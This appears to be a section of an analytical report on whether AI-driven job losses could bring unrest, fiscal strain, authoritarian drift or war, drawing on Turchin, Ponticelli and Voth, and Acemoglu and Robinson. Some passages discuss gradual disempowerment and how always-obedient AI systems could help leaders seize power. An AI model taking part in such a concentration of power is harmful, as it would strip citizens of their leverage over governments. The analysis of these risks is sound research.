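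If the elite means people in rare positions, such as professors or well-known writers, there have always been too many candidates. New history PhDs outnumbered academic vacancies about as badly in the 1970s as they do now. Mounk adds that mainly working-class voters are behind America's recent political realignment. Turchin could reply that such voters need leaders from the elite, and that Donald Trump's movement has plenty of such leaders.

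Turchin's own evidence mostly concerns the rich. In the 2013 paper, he showed that the share of American households worth more than $10 million, adjusted for inflation, rose from 0.08 per cent in 1983 to 0.40 per cent in 2007. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives grew by 54 per cent between 2000 and 2010, then fell somewhat in 2012. These figures support the idea that more wealthy people are competing for office. We can learn little from them about salaried professionals, and AI could easily create more millionaires while reducing the demand for lawyers.

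Mounk's figures predate the latest payroll data, and a theory that fits the 2010s badly could still fit the 2030s. Mounk says that nearly all disappointed academics and writers could earn more than the median wage within five years, for instance as advertising executives or university administrators. But AI may shrink these office jobs at the same time. Such a squeeze still seems some way off. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* finds that the newest graduates are entering a better job market than the class before them.

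The evidence for the other half of the theory, the falling living standards that Turchin calls immiseration, also depends on the measure used. He reports in *The Structural-Demographic State of America II* (2025) that the real median wage stagnated until the late 1990s and then rose by 25 per cent by 2024. The stress index uses wages relative to GDP per head, so it can rise while ordinary people are getting richer. Using the index to predict unrest therefore assumes that people will rebel over a smaller share of a growing economy.

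### Testing cycles on a few cases

Supporters of the theory have studied about 20 crises in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. Turchin and Korotayev concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because the theory grew out of the same data, but say that most later ones used new evidence. A bigger problem is that researchers mostly chose these cases because a crisis had happened. Britain in the 1830s and 1840s is an exception, since the Chartists, a mass movement for workers' voting rights, did not cause a revolution. Heath writes that about 75 per cent of past societies in this predicament suffered some kind of political collapse. That figure would be a useful guide to the risk only if the sample included the societies that came under similar pressure and avoided a crisis.

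Turchin's modelled index rises after 1840 and rises sharply in the 1850s, just before the American Civil War. This timing fits the theory, but the model covers four north-eastern states and does not include slavery, the issue over which the southern states seceded.

Turchin also calculated the size and income of the American elite from the relative wage instead of counting elites directly. Two of the index's three components therefore depend on the same wage series, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), who also use the index, ran into similar gaps. They say in *Political Stress* that some parts of the index require modelling, extrapolation or "an educated guess".

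*Book Review* (Alexander 2019) raised the possibility that Turchin, in his book on American history, *Ages of Discord*, had picked the data series that fitted his theory. In *Why Theory Is Important*, Turchin accepts that the United States has been through only one and a half cycles, but says he developed the theory on pre-industrial societies and then used America as a new test. He also says the theory determines which series matter, so the failure of the exchange rate or bond yields to follow the cycle does not count against it.

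This is a fair answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but the theory remains hard to refute. American murder rates fell in the 1990s while the structural pressures were growing. Turchin suggests that mass imprisonment may explain this and adds that murder is not one of the theory's main drivers. Both points may be true, but a reader cannot easily tell what pattern would have counted against the theory.

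Zeng, Blank and Schroeder describe a different danger in *Using AI to model future societal instability*. Their model, which compares the United States, Sweden, India and China, leaves out education. They think it more likely that ageing populations will need more spending than governments can raise in tax.

Georg Orlandi and Peter Turchin have begun a stricter test of the theory, using Japan. According to *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory* on Turchin's website, they published projections of the country's political stress up to 2050 in September 2025 and plan to check them after ten years. They also intend to compare the theory's drivers with those that rival theories propose, a comparison missing from the American forecast. In *America at 250* (2026), Turchin already calls the likelihood of "real violence" in the United States high.

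### Graduates without jobs, from Seoul to Tunis

The idea that unemployed graduates are dangerous is older than Turchin's theory and has better support. Mounk traces it to Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1968 that "alienated university graduates prepare revolutions". South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates in 1960 as the profession could absorb. Student protests helped bring down the country's president that April. Mounk accepts that similar gaps between education and jobs destabilised India in the 1970s and Egypt in the 2000s.

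Turchin says that young people with advanced degrees were the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring, but the only source his essay cites for this is Goldstone's book, published 20 years before the Arab Spring. More direct evidence comes from the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor, who found in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012) that schooling had expanded quickly in the Arab world while job prospects stayed weak, especially in the countries that had major uprisings.

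This agrees with the theory that frustrated expectations can bring down governments. But Campante and Chor write about the schooling of whole populations, in which most people were never candidates for the elite, and their explanation does not depend on a debt crisis. The uprisings also took place under autocrats whom people could not vote out.

The political scientist Henrik Urdal tested a related idea in *A Clash of Generations?* (2006), using data on armed conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and on terrorism and riots from 1984 to 1995. Unusually large numbers of young people raised the risk of all three. When a large young generation coincided with an expansion of higher education, the risk of terrorism appeared to rise further, but the risk of riots, one of the two measures Turchin and Korotayev used to score the 2010 forecast, did not. The theory therefore has some support on youth, but its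 support on education is limited to terrorism.

The American youth bulge peaked in the late 2010s, which suggests less unrest now. Turchin agrees about the peak in a comment below his essay on AI, though he does not think the youth bulge is the most important driver of unrest. AI also differs from the Arab case because it could take work from people in mid-career as well as from new graduates. Mid-career workers have more experience and better contacts than a 23-year-old, but many also have a mortgage and a family, so they have more to lose by joining a revolt.

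### Keeping graduates on the government's side

The Small Wars Journal article casts doubt on three remedies. Free basic services might calm discontented workers, but they are expensive, and the wealthy usually block the taxes that would pay for them. Governments could limit the number of would-be elites, as China does by steering young people away from universities, but many Chinese parents have resisted this, and free societies would probably tolerate it even less. Turchin also opposes restricting access to university, according to his website's description of an October 2026 article in *Le Monde*.

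The third remedy is to hire surplus graduates into government jobs. Heath warns that this could encourage more people to seek elite careers and give them more reason to fight for control of the state. In the stress index, a 10 per cent increase in government posts per head is cancelled out if it also increases government debt by 10 per cent, and stress then falls only if the new jobs also raise average elite income. Paying for the jobs from taxes would avoid the extra debt, but that becomes harder if AI is also reducing the wages that the government taxes.

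## State revenue, legitimacy and the loss of workers' leverage

Rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue by taxing people's work. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, governments could run short of money just as more people need help, and spending cuts might then lead to riots. Some writers instead fear that a government might stop caring what its people want once it no longer needs them as taxpayers or soldiers, and that the country could become calmer and less free.

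### How much revenue depends on wages

The average country in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, raised 23.7 per cent of its tax revenue from personal income tax and 25.5 per cent from social security contributions in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Corporate income tax supplied only 11.9 per cent. In the United States, personal income tax and social security contributions together supplied 63.5 per cent.

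Some personal income tax falls on dividends and other capital income, but OECD (2025) found that most countries' dependence on employment pay has lessened only somewhat since 2011, and that such pay was the tax's main source in all 29 countries with data. In the European Union, labour taxes made up 51.5 per cent of revenue in 2024 and capital taxes 21.6 per cent (European Commission, 2026).

Governments also tax labour at a higher rate than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that EU taxes take 37.0 per cent of labour income and 19.6 per cent of capital income. Employees' pay makes up 51.9 per cent of value added, which is roughly what the economy produces. The table shows what happens to revenue if that share falls by 10 percentage points and the economy stays the same size.

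| Per €100 of value added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income | €51.90 | €41.90 |
| Capital income | €48.10 | €58.10 |
| Tax on labour at 37.0% | €19.20 | €15.50 |
| Tax on capital at 19.6% | €9.43 | €11.39 |
| Total | €28.63 | €26.89 |

The loss depends only on the gap between the two tax rates:

lost revenue = 10 × (0.370 − 0.196) = €1.74

That is about 6 per cent of what the government collected from incomes. Raising the tax rate on capital from 19.6 to 22.6 per cent would recover it if owners did not move their capital abroad. Economic growth of 6.5 per cent would also recover it if the government's costs did not rise.

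The cost of public services would probably rise, because richer people want better hospitals and schools. Nurses and teachers also become more expensive when wages rise elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues model a case in which machines take over a further 10 per cent of all tasks, in public services as well as private firms. The labour share then falls by about 10 percentage points and the economy grows by 31 per cent. If public services expand as much as people want, the budget deficit still grows by 1.85 per cent of value added, but if the government freezes services at their present level, it shrinks by 3.55 per cent. Services could expand by 19.9 per cent without increasing the deficit.

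In this model, wages adjust until everyone has work, so it leaves out the cost of unemployment benefits, the cost that matters most in a rapid upheaval. In a smaller scenario, Bastani and colleagues find that the deficit can grow even with services frozen if foreigners own the new machines, because the profits leave the country and escape some of its taxes. Most countries do not have a leading AI company, so this case may be closer to their situation than the one in which citizens own everything.

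### Budget cuts and unrest in Europe

A government short of money can raise taxes or cut spending, and in Europe unrest went together with spending cuts rather than tax rises. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) studied 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008, using newspaper reports to count demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempts to overthrow the government.

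Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year when government spending was rising, and moderate cuts made no difference. The average rose to 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3 per cent of GDP, and to about 4 when they reached 5 per cent. Tax rises had little or no effect. The extra incidents were mainly demonstrations, riots and strikes, while the number of assassinations and coup attempts changed little.

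Recessions can cause both budget cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth. They found that cuts mattered more than the recession. For a country whose economy was shrinking by 2 per cent, they predict ten times as many incidents after a cut of 10 per cent of GDP as after a cut of 1 per cent. If the economy instead shrank by 10 per cent, the number would less than triple.

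They also looked at the part of each country's cuts that was predictable from its neighbours' earlier policies, on the theory that governments copy each other. The link with unrest remained. But neighbours often share crises as well as ideas, so this method does not rule out every common cause.

On this evidence, lost tax revenue alone would probably not cause much unrest. Even in the ten-point case, the extra deficit would be about 1.7 per cent of GDP, below the level at which incidents became more common. The danger is greater if automation speeds up in a recession, as it has before, because the government might then have to cut spending much more.

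In the published study, budget cuts were associated with unrest only in democracies. An earlier draft reported broadly similar responses in democracies and autocracies, so this difference is less certain than the main result. If the difference is real, it may be because people in autocracies were too afraid to protest, not because they minded the cuts less.

A government that loses legitimacy may also collect less tax from the same incomes. The European Commission notes that enforcement can never fully make up for a lack of public trust, because tax collection depends on people being willing to pay.

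### Why rulers shared power

The threat of unrest may be one reason ordinary people have the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave up power because they feared revolution.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. In some years the poor are organised well enough to overthrow the elite and take over the economy, though a revolution would destroy part of it. The elite can buy them off, but it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. Giving the poor the vote is a more believable promise, because it lets them set taxes themselves in later years.

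Suppose, using invented numbers, that a poor person earns 50 a year, would get 62.5 a year after a revolution, and would get 65 in a democracy that taxes the rich. The elite could instead pay each poor person an extra 15, but would do so only in dangerous years. If one year in five is dangerous, the payments raise average income to 53. That is less than the 62.5 from revolution, so the elite has to offer the vote. If nine years in ten are dangerous, average income is 63.5, and the payments are enough to prevent a revolution.

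A constant threat can thus lead to welfare payments without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. They later corrected the paper's conditions for each outcome, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The example above therefore illustrates their reasoning but does not give an exact threshold.

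British history broadly fits the theory. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, soon after the Swing riots, and again in 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and income inequality fell. But the timing does not prove that fear was the motive. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three other explanations: changing values, competition between factions of the elite, and pressure from the middle class. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform.

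In the example, AI could make revolution either more or less attractive. If it cut the poor person's wage from 50 to 40, revolution would become more tempting. But rulers might be able to switch off the AI systems, or the owners might keep them abroad, so revolutionaries would capture much less. If a revolution would leave people with less than they already earned, the elite would not need to offer them money or votes. Surveillance that stopped people from organising would have the same effect.

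Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rulers cannot take the vote away from people who already have it, so we cannot use their model to find out whether rulers could.

### Governments that do not need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that existing democracies are also at risk. Governments serve their people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. If AI did the work of employees, officials and soldiers, elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to respond to the public. This could happen gradually, and without any AI system trying to seize power.

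*Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine, argues that a state that taxes wages has a reason to pay for schools, roads and courts, because it gains when its people become more productive. A state funded by taxes on AI companies does not gain in this way. Drago and Laine expect such a state to neglect its people, and they call the incentive to do so the intelligence curse.

Drago and Laine also compare drones to bronze and iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power spread more widely. Drago and Laine expect autonomous drones to concentrate power as bronze did, by making armed uprisings hopeless. Cheap drones might equally spread power as iron did, since rebels can buy them too.

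Retired people are a problem for both arguments. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Cash benefits, including pensions, amount to 17.6 per cent of value added in the EU. Pensioners vote, which apparently gives them considerable influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have never had to rely on votes alone, because their children still work and pay taxes. We don't know how well voting would protect people if almost nobody worked.

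Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They say the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But corporate tax already supplied 32.4 per cent of Colombia's tax revenue in 2023 and 25.3 per cent of Chile's, so a high share does not by itself show that a government has stopped needing its workers.

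According to Jedlička, accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume that AI progress continues without interruption. If a financial crash or political backlash interrupted that progress, people would still have much of their leverage when they reacted. Workers who expect to lose their bargaining power have a reason to use it early, for instance by striking for a legal claim on AI profits while employers still need them.

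### What oil shows

Rentier states, which live on income from a few assets instead of taxing their people's work, are the closest existing comparison, but they differ a great deal. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 a person and had each been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's ruling circle kept most of the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

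Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats provide welfare when they fear revolt, which is consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Their argument implies that AI would be most dangerous to ordinary people if it removed rulers' fear of revolt.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Many studies have found that countries with more oil are less democratic, and the political scientist Michael Ross is a leading defender of the view that oil wealth blocks transitions to democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons can mislead, because an oil-rich monarchy may have been undemocratic for reasons that existed long before anyone found oil. They instead followed each country over time and found no tendency for it to become less democratic as it came to depend more on oil or minerals.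 The version published in 2011 reached the same conclusion.

In a reply, *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) accept that this may be right for the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the oil profits. Governments in developing countries gained control of those profits during the 1970s. Andersen and Ross find that from about 1980 oil had a strong negative effect on transitions to democracy, and that combining the two periods hides this effect.

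If they are right, AI would start to resemble oil only when a government took a large share of the profits, by taxing AI companies heavily or taking them over. Private companies receive most of the profits today. Unfortunately, heavy taxes on AI are also the most obvious way to replace lost taxes on wages.

The dispute is mainly about whether autocracies become democracies, so it is less relevant to the United States or Germany. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. This is somewhat reassuring about rich democracies, although oil never replaced their workers or soldiers.

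### Surveillance and repression

The best-known evidence on AI and protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, but it led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than it did elsewhere. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, including products for private customers.

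In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of domestic unrest. This does not show that the systems worked as well abroad as in China, which also has a large police force and tightly controls the internet.

AI surveillance could make a state both more stable and less free. In Fearon and Laitin's account, rebels survive because the police cannot find them. A government that can track faces, phones and payments can arrest organisers before a group forms, which makes civil war less likely. It can also use these tools against trade unions and opposition parties. Such a country would appear peaceful in the Uppsala conflict data, which count deaths, not arrests.

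Such stability may be fragile. Rulers learn from protests what people are angry about, and a government that prevents them may not notice how unpopular it has become. If the surveillance later failed, or the people running it changed sides, the government could face a crisis with little warning. A government that did not need its people's work would also lose less by killing them. Such killings would appear in the Uppsala data as one-sided violence even if nobody fought back.

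### Seizing power without soldiers' consent

A leader who wants to seize power has always needed other people's help. Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers limit a government because they may become disloyal if it badly mistreats the part of the population they come from, and because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

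Suppose a president who has lost an election can stay in office by force only if ten commanders all obey, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64 per cent (0.8² = 0.64). Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent, but automation would still leave fewer people who could refuse.

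AI systems could in principle also refuse unlawful orders if their developers trained them to. That would protect a country only if no single person could retrain or replace them. Surveillance would make it easier to catch plotters outside the government. Coups by junior officers might therefore become rarer, while people already in office might be able to seize power more easily. A contested seizure of power could also leave it unclear who controls a country's nuclear weapons.

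No government can yet do without human soldiers and police, so this danger is further off than the loss of tax revenue. There is also no past case of an automated army to learn from.

### Could AI pay for people's consent?

People might accept having less influence if AI made them much richer. In Bastani and colleagues' model, tax receipts rise in every case where services keep up with demand, though more slowly than the economy. In a smaller scenario, where machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services, the deficit grows by 0.87 per cent of value added. Governments could more than cover this by raising cash benefits only in line with prices, which would save about 2.0 per cent of value added. Pensioners would be no poorer than before, but their incomes would fall behind everyone else's.

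Collecting the money could be harder than these figures suggest. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes proposals to tax AI by the token, the small unit of text in which providers measure use. Dave Friedman objects that providers decide what counts as a token, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. The price of a token has also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed tax per token would soon far exceed the price. A tax on domestic providers would also favour foreign ones.

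*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that, in the short run, a tax on capital reduces inequality more if it pays for a basic income than if it pays for wage subsidies. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model of conflict, only the wage subsidy makes people less likely to fight. A government worried about inequality might therefore choose a different policy from one worried about armed groups.

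Payments can also weaken the people who receive them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government gains economic leverage over citizens who live on its support. Drago and Laine raise a related objection to Oman's example, that a ruler who grants welfare out of fear can withdraw it once the fear has gone. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote solved this problem.

Norway has invested its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. The state owns the fund, so Norwegians control it only through elections. If citizens personally owned shares in AI companies, a government would have to confiscate property to cut off their income, which is usually harder than reducing a benefit. But people who lost their jobs might have to sell those shares to pay their bills, and ownership could become concentrated again within a few years.

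## Whether trouble at home leads states to fight abroad

A leader who is losing support may be tempted to start a conflict abroad to distract the public. Political scientists call this a diversionary war. Shakespeare's Henry IV advises his son to "busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels", a line that Powell (2014) quotes in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*.

Domestic crisis can also lead to war more slowly, by changing who governs. The new rulers may want a war their predecessors did not, and may start it years after the economy has recovered. The evidence for diversionary war is mixed, but this slower route contributed to the Second World War. Most countries that went through the Great Depression, however, did not attack anyone.

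### Why a leader might gamble on war

An unpopular leader can gain from a war that harms the country. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war has a 40 per cent chance of success. Victory would give the leader a 90 per cent chance of staying in office, and defeat a 10 per cent chance:

chance of staying in office after a war = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 per cent

A leader with a 25 per cent chance of staying in power in peacetime has a reason to fight even though the country will probably lose, while a leader with a 70 per cent chance has none.

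The example assumes that voters reward victory. Levy, in *Domestic Politics and War* (1989), wrote that support for an American president always rises just after the use of force, however unwise the action. But Bradley Lian and John Oneal (1993) examined 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found that the president's approval rating did not change on average. It rose by only 2 or 3 points even when the news coverage was prominent. Large rises happen, but they can fade quickly. George H. W. Bush's approval reached 89 per cent after the Gulf War of 1991, and he lost the next year's election.

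A foreign threat can also divide a country further. The sociologist Lewis Coser argued that conflict with outsiders unites a group only if it already has some unity and its members think the threat concerns all of them. The historian Arno Mayer added that leaders know this and avoid war when tensions at home are acute or defeat is likely. If both are right, leaders are most tempted to start a war when unrest is serious enough to threaten them but not so severe that they cannot risk fighting. AI job losses that made a country almost ungovernable might then be less likely to cause a diversionary war than losses that caused milder discontent.

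Rival governments may recognize that a leader in trouble at home is tempted to start a dispute abroad, and they can avoid giving that leader a pretext, for instance by postponing a naval exercise or settling a fishing dispute. Scholars call this strategic conflict avoidance. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis (1997) studied 18 rich democracies from 1952 to 1988. They found little evidence that leaders in trouble at home behaved more aggressively, but some evidence that other states started fewer disputes with them.

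Rivals may instead attack a country in turmoil because it is weak. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought such attacks had been more common than diversionary wars, but Levy, who cites him, considers the question unresolved. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, a year after the Iranian revolution, and Iran's new government used the invasion to strengthen its hold on the country.

Leaders can also blame foreigners without going to war. If office workers were losing their jobs to AI, a government could tax foreign AI services, ban them, or accuse another country of stealing its technology. These measures could damage relations between states, but they are much less risky for a leader than an invasion.

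### The statistical record

Early statistical studies found almost no relationship between conflict inside a country and conflict with other states. When researchers allowed for differences such as the type of government, some found a weak positive relationship. Historians repeatedly found leaders who seemed to have gone to war for domestic reasons. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia's interior minister reportedly said that the country needed "a short victorious war to stem the tide of revolution". Levy also cites Richard Rosecrance, who compared periods of European history from 1740 to 1960 and found that insecurity among ruling elites was associated with war.

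Levy tentatively concluded that the link between domestic and foreign conflict was stronger than the statistics implied. Most of the early studies covered only 1955 to 1960, a peaceful and unusual period. They also correlated the two without testing which came first, although war can cause unrest by raising taxes or weakening the police. And if Coser and Mayer are right, a study that pools moderate and severe unrest could miss an effect that exists only at moderate levels.

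The historical cases also have a weakness, because historians mostly study crises that ended in war. They rarely examine why other governments that faced strikes and riots stayed at peace.

Later studies covered longer periods and used better measures, but their results still conflicted. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans (2003) found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose, the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts. John Oneal and Jaroslav Tir (2006), using data for 1921 to 2001, found that poor economic growth made democracies, but not autocracies, more likely to start a dispute in which people died.

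Wars are so rare that even a sizeable effect is hard to detect. If trouble at home raised a country's yearly chance of starting a war from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, a researcher would expect 15 wars instead of 10 in 1,000 country-years of crisis. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The mixed results therefore make a large, general effect unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

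### Argentina in 1982 and Turkey in 1974

*The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel 2010) tested the theory of diversion on two cases that seem to fit it best, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, and found little support in either. If diversion cannot explain these cases, it probably explains few others.

Turkey had an obvious external reason to act. On 15 July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus by people who wanted to unite the island with Greece, which threatened the Turkish Cypriot minority. Turkish troops landed five days later.

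Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands is the best-known supposed example of a diversionary war. In the usual account, an unpopular military junta invaded to win back public support. A large crowd demonstrated against the government on 30 March, and troops landed on the islands on 2 April.

Testimony that Argentina declassified in 2012 contradicts this account. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) uses this testimony, which officers and ministers gave in secret and under oath to an official inquiry within a year of the war. The junta took the key formal decision on 5 January, at least two months before its position at home deteriorated. It first planned to land on 15 May but brought the date forward because of a confrontation on the nearby island of South Georgia.

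The junta also made little effort to benefit from a rally in public support. It had no propaganda campaign ready, and the economy minister learned of the invasion only afterwards. The same regime had been aggressive when it was popular. In December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the football World Cup and with the economy recovering, it sent forces to seize disputed islands from Chile. A storm stopped them about twenty nautical miles from the coast, and the Pope then mediated.

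Schenoni and colleagues instead attribute the invasion to Argentina's decline relative to its neighbours. They rely on prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to recover a loss than to make a gain. Argentines regarded the islands as lost territory, and the small group that made the decision did not have to listen to diplomats or intelligence officers who might have urged caution. If they are right, losing international standing because of AI would be more dangerous than unemployment. That danger is part of the wider problem of shifts in power between states.

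This evidence is strong, but officers who had lost a war had reason to deny, even under oath, that they had started it for popularity. Domestic politics also played some part. Schenoni and colleagues cite historical research in which General Leopoldo Galtieri accepted the invasion plan in return for the navy's support for his presidency, which began on 22 December 1981. If this is right, he accepted the plan to win the support of admirals rather than the public.

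Levy describes similar bargains elsewhere. A faction may want a foreign confrontation because it would weaken a rival inside the government, or several factions may support war for different reasons, as most factions did in France in 1792. Upheaval caused by AI could thus encourage war by dividing a government, even if the public showed no interest in fighting. An observer who watched only opinion polls and protests would probably miss this risk.

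### Financial crises and extremist votes

Economic crises can also bring new people to power. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. In the five years after a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent on average, equivalent to a rise from 10 to 13 per cent of the vote. Governing majorities shrank and parliaments became more fragmented, which made it harder to agree on a response. Most of these effects faded within a decade.

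Ordinary recessions, even severe ones, did not have the same effect. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters blame a financial crisis on bankers and politicians, and resent paying to rescue the people who caused it.

Mass unemployment from AI could resemble either a recession or a financial crisis. If jobs disappeared gradually and nobody in particular seemed responsible, voters might treat it like a recession. But AI has identifiable owners who would be getting rich at the same time, which would make them easier to blame. A crash in AI investment that brought down banks would be a financial crisis. The studies of imports and robots in richer countries also found gains for the right, so the right can gain without a banking crisis.

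A government's response to a crisis matters as well as the crisis. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà et al., 2021) compared about 1,000 German districts in the four elections from 1930 to 1933. The Nazi vote rose more where spending cuts and tax increases had been harsher. An earlier version put the difference at 2 to 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of austerity. The pattern also appeared between neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, so regional culture is less likely to explain it.

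An effect of that size accounts for only part of the Nazi rise. But it suggests that if a government lost tax revenue to automation and responded with deep spending cuts, it could strengthen extremists as well as provoke the kind of protests that Ponticelli and Voth found. The people who turn to extremists need not be the ones who lost their jobs. Gary King and colleagues (2008) found that unemployed Germans tended to support the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who were getting poorer but faced little risk of unemployment.

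### From the Depression to war

In Germany, ten years separated the crash of 1929 from the invasion of Poland:

1. American lenders withdrew money from Germany and demand fell. By early 1932 about six million people were registered as unemployed.
2. In March 1930 the governing coalition broke up in a dispute over how to pay for unemployment insurance. The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, had no majority in parliament and imposed austerity by presidential decree.
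3. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 18.3 per cent in 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932.
4. That share fell to 33.1 per cent in November. Conservative politicians nevertheless persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor in January 1933, expecting to control him.
5. Hitler abolished democracy within months and rearmed. Germany took over Austria in 1938, dismembered Czechoslovakia, and invaded Poland in September 1939.

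The second and fourth steps depended on choices that politicians could have made differently. A larger relief budget might have saved the coalition, and Hindenburg could have appointed someone else.

By 1939 Germany was short of workers, so mass unemployment cannot explain the timing of the war. Levy accepts that Hitler used foreign policy to strengthen his position at home, but thinks this was probably not the war's main cause. Hitler had set out his plans for expansion in the east in the 1920s, and the Depression later helped put him in charge of a powerful state.

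In Japan, the political backlash against the slump came largely from the army, rather than from voters as in Germany. The price of silk collapsed as American demand fell, ruining many farm families that depended on it. Nationalist officers blamed party politicians and big business. In September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed the Chinese and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered this and could not stop it.

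Naval officers murdered Japan's prime minister in May 1932, and no party politician led another government until after the Second World War. The economy recovered quickly under finance minister Takahashi Korekiyo, but he then tried to limit military spending, and rebel soldiers killed him in 1936. Full-scale war with China began the next year. The United States then imposed embargoes, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

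The Depression was not the only cause of Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931. Officers of the same army had murdered the region's ruler in 1928, before the Depression began. Hard times made the seizure more popular and left the civilian government with fewer defenders.

Some countries had deep slumps during the Depression without starting wars, so much else must have gone wrong in those that did. The United States and Canada had slumps about as deep as Germany's, and their voters replaced one democratic government with another. Chile suffered one of the world's worst collapses in trade. Its ruler fell in 1931 and several short-lived governments followed, but it did not attack its neighbours.

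Smaller wars also began during the Depression. Bolivia, whose income from tin had collapsed, fought Paraguay from 1932 to 1935, and historians disagree about how much domestic trouble contributed to the war. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, but Mussolini had been in power since 1922, years before the Depression began.

Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke (2013) found that the slump helped the far right most in countries that had not been democracies for long and already had extremist parties. Germany also wanted to avenge a defeat, and both Germany and Japan had the industry to build a large army. Most rich countries today are older democracies that are not seeking territory from their neighbours. Among the great powers, China and Russia are exceptions. China claims Taiwan, Russia is already fighting for Ukrainian land, and voters in neither country can replace the leadership.

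### Revolutions and unstable democracies

In *Revolution and War* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that revolutions make war more likely because they leave the new regime and its neighbours both afraid and overconfident. Neighbouring governments fear that the revolution will spread, but think the new regime is too disorganised to defend itself. The revolutionaries fear an invasion, but expect people in other countries to rise up and help them. Each side therefore has a reason to strike early and wrongly expects to win easily. France went to war with Austria in 1792, three years after its revolution began, and Iraq underestimated Iran when it invaded in 1980, the year after Iran's revolution.

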